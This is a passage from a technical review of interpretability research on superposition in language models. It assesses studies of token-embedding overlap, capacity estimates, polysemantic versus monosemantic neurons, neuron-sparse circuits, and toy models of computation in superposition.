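The fit is much weaker evidence that overlaps cause the loss, because wider models in these families also have more layers, and the parameter count grows roughly as $m^{2.5}$. Liu and colleagues accept that depth should affect the loss too. They suggest that well-designed models balance width and depth so that both contributions to the loss shrink at a similar rate, but they did not train language models that differ only in width. They also cite an older theory in which the loss follows a $1/m$ law because a wider network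 averages over more noisy copies of the same computation. They consider this theory less relevant to language models because it assumes the network has spare capacity.

Shi and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that the fits support an empirical connection, but that its mechanism "remains to be established". They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. By the grades used earlier, that would test for a shared cause.

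### Many arrangements have the same average overlap

The $1/m$ overlap is even less informative about shape, because random vectors have it too. The $m$ squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each averages $1/m$ if the direction is random. The overlap with any other unit vector is the coordinate along that vector, so its square also averages $1/m$. An output matrix initialised with random numbers would therefore have rows of nonzero length and a mean squared overlap of about $1/m$ before any training.

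Very orderly arrangements give nearly the same average. The lower bound on total squared overlap from the previous section, $n(n-m)/m$, is $(n-m)/(m(n-1))$ per pair, which is close to $1/m$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. Every arrangement of unit vectors that fills the space evenly reaches this bound. The table compares three ways of placing 49,152 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The middle one is idealised, since an exact arrangement may not exist for these numbers.

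| Arrangement | Mean squared overlap | Variance of squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | $1/m$ | About $2/m^2$ |
| Equal angles between all pairs of lines | $0.92/m$ | 0 |
| 2,048 perpendicular planes, each with a regular 24-sided polygon | $0.92/m$ | About 1,400 times the random value |

The mean is almost the same for the polygons as for random directions, but the variance is much higher, because vectors in the same plane overlap heavily while those in different planes don't overlap at all. In Liu and colleagues' toy networks, the variance for the more frequent features was below the random value as long as frequencies were fairly even. Those features were therefore close to having equal angles between them, which rules out a division into small perpendicular shapes. So the pentagons and opposite pairs that Elhage and colleagues found are missing even from a close variant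 of their toy model. One possible reason is the pull towards length 1, which prevents the network from dropping features.

Liu and colleagues report this comparison only for the toy model. They also list token frequencies and overlaps separately, without checking whether rare tokens overlap more than common ones, as the toy models predict. Their measurements support dense packing in the output matrix but don't establish how the token vectors are arranged.

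### How many directions could fit?

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried to turn overlap into a count. The first step is to compute the cosine between every pair of token embeddings and take the mean plus two standard deviations as $\varepsilon$, the overlap that the model tolerates between unrelated directions. The second step is a simulation. Guha placed up to 32,000 vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions, adjusted them to make the largest overlap as small as possible, and fitted the result with

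$$k \le m \exp\!\left(\frac{m\,\varepsilon^2}{C}\right), \qquad C \approx 1.293,$$

where $k$ is the number of directions that fit. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, with 4,096 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.0645$, Guha estimates a capacity of about 40 million directions.

That number comes from a version of the formula with four fitted constants. The one-constant version above gives about 2.2 billion for the same model. Both versions fit the simulated data closely, but 40 million is more than a thousand times the largest number of vectors simulated, and they diverge when extrapolated that far. Guha warns that absolute capacities are unreliable because they depend exponentially on $\varepsilon^2$, and recommends using them only to compare models. The estimate also assumes that features can overlap as much as token embeddings do, which nobody has tested, and it measures how many directions could exist,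 not how many the model uses.

The two steps also use $\varepsilon$ differently. The value taken from the embeddings describes typical overlaps, whereas the formula limits the largest one. If the overlaps follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 2% of them lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so over ten million pairs of Llama's 32,000 tokens would exceed $\varepsilon$. This difference undermines Guha's argument that training must have found a much tighter packing because only about 277 random vectors could stay within $\varepsilon = 0.0645$. That limit also applies to the largest overlap. Cosines between random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, so taking two standard deviations above the mean, as for the embeddings, gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.031 for any number of vectors. This is about half of Llama's value, so by this measure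 the trained embeddings are less well separated than random vectors.

Guha also finds that wider models tend to have a smaller $\varepsilon$, and suggests that large models may favor reliable features over capacity, while leaving other explanations open. The random-vector baseline would show the same trend, since its $\varepsilon$ is $2/\sqrt{m}$.

Perhaps the most useful result is that the dozens of models Guha measured split into two groups, one with $\varepsilon$ below 0.1 and the other with $\varepsilon$ above 0.2. The high-$\varepsilon$ group includes both gpt-oss models and the smaller Qwen models. Their embeddings have a clearly positive average cosine similarity, so they are not spread evenly, and the capacity formula gives meaningless values for these models.

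This fits poorly with the $1/m$ pattern. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has 896 dimensions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.36. Whatever mean and standard deviation produced that value, the mean squared cosine must be at least $0.36^2/5 \approx 0.026$, which is 23 times $1/m$. Guha notes that nearly all models in this group use one matrix as both embedding and output matrix, so the same excess should appear in the output matrices that Liu and colleagues measured, and it may account for some of the noise in their data. Evenly spread token vectors are therefore common among large models but not universal.

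### Pentagons, tetrahedra and opposite pairs

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Guha looked for the toy model's polytopes in a language model. Shi and colleagues' survey reports these shapes only from trained toy models. It is therefore still an open question whether features in language models form pentagons or tetrahedra.

There is some indirect evidence against opposite pairs, the most common shape in the 2022 toy model, in language models. The two vectors in such a pair have a cosine near −1, so a model that stored many tokens this way should have a visible group of strongly negative cosines. In the embeddings that Guha examined, the cosines are instead shifted slightly toward positive values, and the positive tail, which contains related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", is longer than the negative one. This evidence is weak because a small number of pairs could go unnoticed among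 hundreds of millions of cosines.

A direct search for pentagons would be easy for tokens. Non-adjacent directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of −0.809, which is about 50 standard deviations from the average for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so even a badly deformed pentagon would stand out. The search is harder for features that are not tokens, because the method used to estimate their directions could itself create a shape.

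### One decoder for the toy and for real models

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) applies the same reading method to a toy network and to language models. The method keeps only the sign of each coordinate in the residual stream. It defines a concept such as "animal" from about 50 example tokens, by finding the coordinates whose signs separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. A new token's score is the share of those coordinates on which it has the expected sign.

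In four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, these scores separated a concept's tokens from other tokens almost perfectly for nearly all of 175 concepts. The method found none of the concepts in untrained copies of two of the models and 11 of the 175 in an untrained copy of a third, so the sign patterns result from training.

Nalagatla and colleagues also trained five versions of the 2022 toy model, with 20 to 200 features in 5 or 20 dimensions. Reading signs identified 88% to 100% of the represented features, exactly as many as projecting onto each feature's own direction. In two versions, 16 features shared five dimensions with a mean absolute cosine of 0.333. Those figures match a polytope formed by every second corner of a five-dimensional cube, so the replication seems to reproduce the toy model's tendency to arrange features as polytopes.

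The two kinds of network may use different codes even though the same decoder works on both. Sign agreement is a rough measure of angle. If two directions are $\theta$ degrees apart and have no special relation to the coordinate axes, on average a fraction $1 - \theta/180$ of their coordinates have the same sign. The decoder should therefore work for almost any set of well-separated directions, whether or not individual coordinates are meaningful.

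The more direct comparison measures, in bits, how much the sign of one coordinate reveals about the sign of another. At 1 bit, either sign would determine the other. The average was 0.043 to 0.071 bits in the five-dimensional toy models, 0.0056 to 0.0063 in the 20-dimensional ones, and 0.0005 to 0.0036 in the language models. Nalagatla and colleagues describe the 20-dimensional toy models as already inside the range of real models, but their averages are higher than those of all the language models. The drop from five to 20 dimensions does support the broader point that the coupling weakens as toy models get more dimensions.

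However, low coupling between coordinates doesn't show that features overlap little. If independent, equally frequent features fill the space evenly, the coordinates of the activation vector are uncorrelated even when every feature overlaps with many others. The study measured angles between features only in the toy model, so its results don't establish how densely features are packed in the language models.

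### Does the length of a vector only set intensity?

All of these comparisons treat a feature as a direction, and in the toy model a longer vector in that direction only means more of the same feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this assumption in common language models with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers for four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different lengths. Each length steers for only one of the tasks.

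The toy model cannot turn a feature on only for a middle range of steering lengths. Adding a vector of length $a$ to its hidden layer makes a feature's reading $\mathrm{ReLU}(sa + b)$, where $s$ depends on the angle and $b$ covers everything else. As $a$ grows, this reading can only rise or only fall. A language model has many more layers after the steered one. It also ends in a softmax, where raising one token's probability lowers the others', and this alone can make a token the most likely one only within a certain range of lengths. The result therefore doesn't show which part of the model is responsible.

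In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task, but whose sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. This result is closer to the toy model's behavior. When the toy model's features form a pentagon, two active features can make an inactive feature between them the largest output. So strong interference between ordinary feature directions might produce the effect, but interference between random directions in a large model would be far too small.

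Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, and finding one in a large space doesn't show that the model itself stores four things along a line. Hewitt replies that directions from sparse autoencoders or averaged activations are no more natural, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on steering to control a model, but it is less convincing as a claim about packing, which concerns the vectors that the model's own layers write. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. The experiments show that the assumption doesn't hold in general, but it could still hold for most features.

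Networks in an earlier study learned to use length in this way without any such search. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. These networks read tokens one at a time and keep everything in a single state vector. All of them learned the task, with accuracies from 95% at 48 dimensions to 100% at 128 and above.

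To find out how the state stores each position, the researchers edited it and checked whether the network then repeated the sequence with the intended change. One edit replaced the part of the state in a subspace assigned to a position. Another did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the third, the researchers assumed that every position uses the same token vectors at a different scale, much as a digit's value in a decimal number depends on its place.

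| Edit succeeds when the state has | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the edit based on scale worked. Csordás and colleagues call what these networks learn "onion" representations, because one has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next. The networks close their input gates gradually, so each new token enters the state at a smaller scale than the last. Wide networks close different gates abruptly at different positions, which gives each position its own subspace. The scale edit also works in the wide networks, so both descriptions can hold for the same state.

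A shortage of dimensions thus changed the type of code in these networks, whereas in the 2022 toy model it changed only the angles. The task may be part of the reason, since a recurrent network has to store the order of the tokens as well as their identity. A transformer has less need to do this because it keeps a separate residual stream for each position and can look back at earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues showed that training alone can produce a code based on length in small recurrent networks. Hewitt showed that language models respond to length in a similar way, but used vectors found by a search. An experiment is still needed to test whether a small and a large value along the same feature direction have different meanings in the activations that a language model produces on ordinary text.

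## Do the neurons of a language model mix unrelated features?

A language model's neurons are inside its MLP blocks, while token vectors are in the residual stream. Toy models shaped what researchers expected of these neurons. In the version of the 2022 toy model that has hidden neurons, rare features share neurons. Most properties of text are rare, and Elhage and colleagues noted that neurons responding to a single feature already seemed uncommon in large language models. Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. In autumn 2026, several researchers challenged that explanation, and some denied that most neurons are polysemantic.

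### The evidence of 2023

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on 100 billion tokens of text. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They thought the layer probably held more features than neurons, and used sparse autoencoders to split its activations into as many as 131,072 features. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, that the median neuron in this model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata had started an OpenAI project, published in 2023, in which language models wrote explanations of neurons. By that project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

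Bricken and colleagues also showed that a polysemantic neuron need not be a sign of superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still mixed features. Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature predicts its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of

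$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Mixing A and B is better, even though the neuron's activation no longer distinguishes them.

This effect depends on the training loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, as in the example, whereas the 2022 toy model minimises squared error, which need not favour this kind of mixing. So polysemantic neurons have a cause in language models that is absent from the toy model, besides the accidents of initialisation that Lecomte and colleagues described. The example also shows that a neuron can be rarely active and still have more than one meaning, which matters for several of the 2026 results.

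### How many neurons does a prediction need?

One argument for studying neurons directly is that only a few of them matter for any given behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activation. Their measure of success was

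$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s(\text{circuit}) - s(\text{nothing})}{s(\text{full model}) - s(\text{nothing})},$$

where $s$ is the difference in score between the correct verb and the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. About 200 neurons were enough for a faithfulness close to 1 on held-out sentences, roughly as few as the features needed from a sparse autoencoder.

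Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP block's output instead of the neurons inside it. With the same ranking method, circuits built from the coordinates of that output were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. This fits the idea that the neurons form a privileged basis and the output coordinates do not. But the result covers only one grammatical choice in sentences built from templates. A neuron that helps with verb agreement there could have an unrelated job in other text.

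Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested general text prediction in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%, which for a model with a loss of 2 would mean a small but noticeable rise of about 6% in perplexity. This is a much smaller rise than would be expected with arbitrary axes. If the activations were spread over the axes like normally distributed random numbers, the strongest 7.8% would hold only about 38% of the vector's squared length.

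*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied within three weeks. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons per token are needed in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

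| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 7.8% figure also excludes the neurons of a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With those neurons included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

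These numbers are a serious problem for explaining a prediction neuron by neuron, because nobody can examine 286,000 neurons, but they are weak evidence about whether neurons mix unrelated features. A larger model probably recognises more features in the same sentence, so the number of active neurons would rise even if each responded to only one feature. Conversely, the one-neuron example from 2023 shows that a model can use very few neurons at a time even when each responds to several unrelated features.

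### How many jobs does one neuron have?

The Qwen and Llama models that most of these studies used have SwiGLU neurons, like gpt-oss. A neuron's activation and its contribution to the residual stream are

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution} = a\,w.$$

Here $x$ is the block's input, $g$, $u$ and $w$ are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The first factor works as a gate and the second can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers call the two signs its poles.

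Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing to neurons that began with one concept and extended to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would call them unrelated, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

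Some of the apparent mixing also came from the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have several unrelated functions because the tool used only the preceding text. Cammarata found that the neuron was often active where the next word was "boat".

Cammarata says in a footnote that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Including weaker activations adds related topics. For example, the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When only strong activations were counted, about 97% of the neurons in some small samples were not arbitrary mixtures.

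Counting each pole separately also makes neurons look less mixed. A neuron that held an opposite pair, the most common arrangement in the 2022 toy model, would have one feature at each pole. The audit would record two poles with one job each, even if the two features were unrelated. The estimate is therefore evidence against neurons that mix many features, but it doesn't show how many neurons hold an opposite pair.

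Tigges and colleagues used a stricter procedure to count a neuron's functions. For each neuron's important activations, they traced which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used the result, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. One neuron that responds to "Colorado" also has a rare mode for "tornado". Whether these two functions are unrelated depends on whether the shared ending "-ado" counts as a relation. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

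They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A judge model given these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling passages in which the neuron fires from random text. But a description can reach 95% even if it covers only one of two features that a neuron responds to. This happens if half of the test passages are random and that feature accounts for nine tenths of the others. A harder test replaced a neuron's activations, token by token, with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, but only where the neuron was strongly active.

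The restriction to strong activity is reasonable, since Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect in the top and bottom 3% of their activation range. But which activations are strong, and what they have in common, depends on the text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on patterns a model must learn within the prompt, on gibberish, on system prompts and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). A neuron could serve one function in ordinary text and another in these inputs, and unusual inputs are especially important to safety researchers.

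Mixture-of-experts models raise a similar issue, because a router sorts the tokens before they reach an expert's neurons. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested may differ, since its routing depends much less on which token it is processing. Cammarata reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, which suggests that routing isn't the whole explanation.

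### What a neuron writes

These counts are all based on what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead consider what the neuron contributes to the model's output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector $w$, so it can fire in very different contexts and still have the same effect in each.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a simple effect on the output, which is to promote the token "John". It does this both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see computer security and the Bible, and would probably call the neuron polysemantic. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at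 once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Their measure suits the worry about superposition well. In the toy model with hidden neurons, each neuron reads and writes with the same weights, so a neuron shared by features A and B affects the outputs for both whenever it fires, and other neurons have to cancel the part that is wrong. If a language model's neurons worked this way, their output vectors should often contain two unrelated concepts. The low rate is strong evidence that this is uncommon in the cases sampled, although the rate depends on the tool that translates output vectors into concepts, which would miss any concept it cannot express.

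A neuron that clearly outputs one concept may still represent that concept incompletely. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to a model's activations steered its behavior about as well as adding vectors from trained methods. Both results are consistent with neurons that have a clear output but fire for only part of a concept, or for more than one reason.

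The researchers who call neurons clean and those who call them mixed can thus look at the same neuron and agree on all the facts:

| What the neuron does | Clean if one counts | Mixed if one counts |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes the same word in unrelated contexts | What it writes | What makes it fire |
| Represents one concept when positive and another when negative | Each pole | The whole neuron |
| Fires strongly for one topic and weakly for several | Strong activations | All activations |
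| Fires for similar idioms in two languages | A broad concept as one job | Each language's idiom as a job |

A neuron is mixed by any of these standards if it fires strongly for two unrelated things on the same pole and promotes both in its output. Superposition in its usual form would produce such neurons, but the 2026 studies found few of them.

### Does the overlap belong only in the residual stream?

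Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers an explanation that keeps part of the toy model. Linsefors expects a typical transformer to store extra features in nearly perpendicular directions in its residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. The claim concerns well-trained networks at or near full capacity, since a network with room to spare does not have to compress features. Linsefors gives four reasons.

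The first argument is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. By a rough calculation, though, superposition in the neurons would add little to the noise from the residual stream. If 100 features are active at strength 1 and all directions are random, the interference in one reading has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/m}$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. That is about 0.16 in a stream of 4,096 dimensions and 0.08 across four times as many neurons. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is 0.17, slightly more than the stream's 0.16. Noise from reading stored features is therefore a weak reason to keep neurons free of overlap. A stronger argument would have to rely on the noise created when shared neurons compute new features, and Linsefors does draw on toy models of that kind of computation.

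Linsefors's second reason, that the stream has much more need for compression, has better support. The neurons of every layer write to the same stream, whereas a layer's neurons only have to hold what that layer computes. The overlapping token vectors that Liu and colleagues measured are also in the stream, at its output end. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe another problem with a crowded stream. Features that never occur together can still have large virtual weights between them, because they pass through the same few dimensions. Unlike Linsefors, they treat neurons as polysemantic and split them into features before measuring anything.

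Language models may still need some compression because they seem to know more facts than they have neurons, an objection Linsefors also raises. One possible answer is that facts share neurons because they share parts. The "John" neuron contributes to at least two facts without mixing two outputs, and a few thousand such neurons can form far more combinations than there are neurons. Consistent with this, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

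Error correction could in principle remove the noise, but Linsefors's third reason is that it is probably not worthwhile. The negative offsets in the 2022 toy model are a simple form of error correction, since they erase weak readings. The ablation by Tigges and colleagues resembles a crude filter of this kind, and it raised the loss by only 2.9%, so discarding weak activations does limited harm in at least one large model. That figure does not measure how much noise the filter removes, and no such filter can catch the large errors that occur when two overlapping features are active together. Whether error correction is worthwhile remains a judgement and needs direct measurement.

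The last reason is empirical. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al.) introduced VPD, a method from Goodfire that splits a model's weight matrices into simpler subcomponents and uses ablation to identify the ones the model needs. According to Linsefors, a co-author, VPD finds fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons. If VPD finds everything the MLP does, the MLP has enough neurons and doesn't need superposition. But a method that looks for a simple description could miss mechanisms that matter only on rare inputs, and the toy models predict that rare features are the ones that will share neurons.

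A low count is also a problem for Linsefors's claim, which is about networks near full capacity. A model with fewer mechanisms than neurons may have spare capacity, in which case the toy model would not predict superposition either. And a low count does not show that each neuron serves only one mechanism. A hundred mechanisms could each spread over a thousand neurons and still have perpendicular directions, just as two features can be perpendicular while lying at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

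### Contradictions and limits

The basic 2022 toy model has no activation function on its hidden layer, so in this respect it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP block. No result on single neurons contradicts it. If Linsefors is right, the mistake was applying the model's lesson to the wrong part of the transformer. The sparse circuits and the ablation results don't contradict the version with hidden neurons either, since it also depends on few features being active at once.

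Of the findings in language models, the low rate of mixed outputs comes closest to contradicting the toy model. In the toy model, features share neurons only when there are more features than neurons, so whether the finding contradicts it depends on how many features Llama has, which nobody knows. The one-layer model of 2023 had only 512 neurons for all of English and much else, so it may have had more features than neurons, while much larger models may not. Both results would then fit the toy model. The toy model also predicts that within one family, trained on similar data, smaller models should have more neurons that write unrelated concepts. Researchers could check this with the released Gemma 3 or Qwen3 models, without training anything.

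Cammarata did something similar with image models, and the results go against the toy model. The early evidence for superposition came largely from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable, so a shortage of neurons cannot have been the main cause of the mixing. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had a separate neuron for each kind.

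By the grades used earlier, this tests for a shared cause, because it changes the factor that the toy model identifies. However, the toy network could not have produced the same result, because its features are independent. No two of them are more alike than any others, so a neuron has no broader concept to represent instead when space runs short.

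## Do toy results about computing with overlapping features hold in transformers?

Most of the toy models so far only store features, but an MLP block in a transformer also has to compute new ones. For example, it might read "French" and "legal text" from the residual stream and write a new feature for French law. Interference then disturbs both the values the block reads and the new ones it writes for later layers.

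### Computing takes more width than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, compared how many neurons a network needs to store features and to compute new ones. The features are either on or off, with only a few on at a time. Each new feature is the AND of two input features, so it is on only when both inputs are. Storing $n$ features so that each remains readable takes a number of neurons proportional to $\log n$, while computing $n$ ANDs takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$ neurons.

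The proof uses the fact that the weights must record which pair of inputs goes with which output. There are $n!$ ways to match $n$ pairs with $n$ outputs, so an architecture that can learn any of these assignments needs weights that hold at least $\log_2(n!)$ bits, or roughly $n \log_2 n$. A square matrix between two layers of $m$ neurons has $m^2$ weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight, $m^2$ must grow at least as fast as $n \log n$. For a million ANDs, $\log_2(n!)$ is about 18.5 million bits, so a single matrix of 8-bit weights must be about 1,500 neurons wide. By contrast, storing a million features takes only some multiple of $\log_2(10^6) \approx 20$ dimensions, and the multiple depends on how much error is acceptable.

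A network can still compute many more features than it has neurons. Adler and Shavit construct one that needs only about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ neurons when at most two inputs are on, so their lower bound is nearly tight. But the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to learn any list of ANDs, and a single fixed list can need fewer neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a network for one fixed list, the ANDs of all pairs of $d$ inputs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts one and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if at least two inputs in its subset are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair gives that pair's AND, with a small error from other active inputs.

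When its inputs overlap, this network needs about $\sqrt{d}$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is roughly the fourth root of the number of ANDs. These results describe growth rates, and the ignored factors can be enormous. Shi and colleagues point out that if every input has its own axis, the required width includes a factor of $(\log d)^8$, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

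A language model's architecture has to be able to learn whatever facts its training text contains, so a bound of Adler and Shavit's kind plausibly limits it. But researchers can't use the bound to determine how many features a trained model computes. Probing for ANDs wouldn't be enough either, because Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random one-layer MLPs already make every pairwise AND readable. Researchers would have to compare a probe's success on a trained model with its success on random weights.

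### A finding that failed inside the toy model

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues published a small network that seemed to have learned to compute in this way. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ embeds 100 features in 1,000 dimensions, an MLP with 50 ReLU neurons adds its output to the embedded vector, and $W_E^T$ reads the features back out. Each feature $x_i$ is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1, and its target output is $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$.

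A network that computed 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignored the rest would have an expected squared error of $1/6$ for each ignored feature when that feature is active, or 0.0833 averaged over all 100 features. The trained network had an average error of about 0.06 and treated all features about equally, so it appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this gain to the residual connection. The embedding directions overlap slightly, so a feature that passes straight through the stream comes back mixed with small amounts of the others. The MLP has to correct this mixing as well as compute the ReLUs. Training the whole network is therefore equivalent to training a plain MLP, without a residual connection, on the labels

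$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^{T}W_E.$$

Braun's group included the mixing matrix $M$ unintentionally. Each of its off-diagonal entries is the negative of the overlap between two embedding directions, typically about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$ in size.

The gain depended on the extra term. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When they used random mixing matrices of increasing size, the loss fell until the typical entry was about 0.03, then rose again. To test whether mixing was useful only for helping training find a good solution, they trained a network with mixing and then continued training on clean labels. The loss immediately returned to the baseline.

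A rough calculation suggests why mixing helps. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$, the linear part of the target is $(\tfrac{1}{2}I + M)x$. Without mixing, this map scales all 100 input directions equally, so favouring some over others doesn't reduce the error. A symmetric random $M$ with entries of about 0.03 spreads the scale factors from about −0.1 to 1.1, so ignoring the 50 weakest directions adds much less error than it would without mixing. The trained weights are consistent with this explanation, because the neurons' input and output directions lie mostly in the space spanned by the eigenvectors of $M$ with the 50 largest eigenvalues.

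Bhagat and colleagues also built a network from $M$ without training. They used semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix as the product of two smaller ones, one of which has no negative entries. The non-negative factor became the input weights and the other became the output weights. The network's loss was below 0.0833 over a range of mixing sizes. The loss followed a similar curve to the trained network's but was higher, and the weights were less sparse, so the factorisation explains only part of what the trained network learned.

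Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. The figure of 0.0833 was also calculated for clean labels, so it is only a rough standard when the labels contain mixing. This second problem doesn't affect the main result, because the labels are clean when $M = 0$.

A different loss produced the behavior that the original network had only seemed to show. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons on the clean ReLU task but minimised the fourth power of the error. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but when raised to the fourth power, the single error is a hundred times the total of the small ones. This loss therefore heavily penalises ignoring a feature completely.

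This network computed all 100 features about equally well. Shi and colleagues describe each feature as using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron as serving 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons made the second feature the largest output in every pair tested. The outputs are too small, with an average slope of 0.81, but a network that ignored half the features would have 28 times the loss. With loss exponents from 2.5 to 8, the network spread the error evenly across features, whereas with squared error it again dropped half of them.

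Squared error was enough to make features share dimensions in the 2022 toy model, but it did not make functions share neurons here. Language models train on cross-entropy, which the toy models did not use, so the toy results don't predict whether a language model computes more functions than it has neurons.

### A test of error correction in six language models

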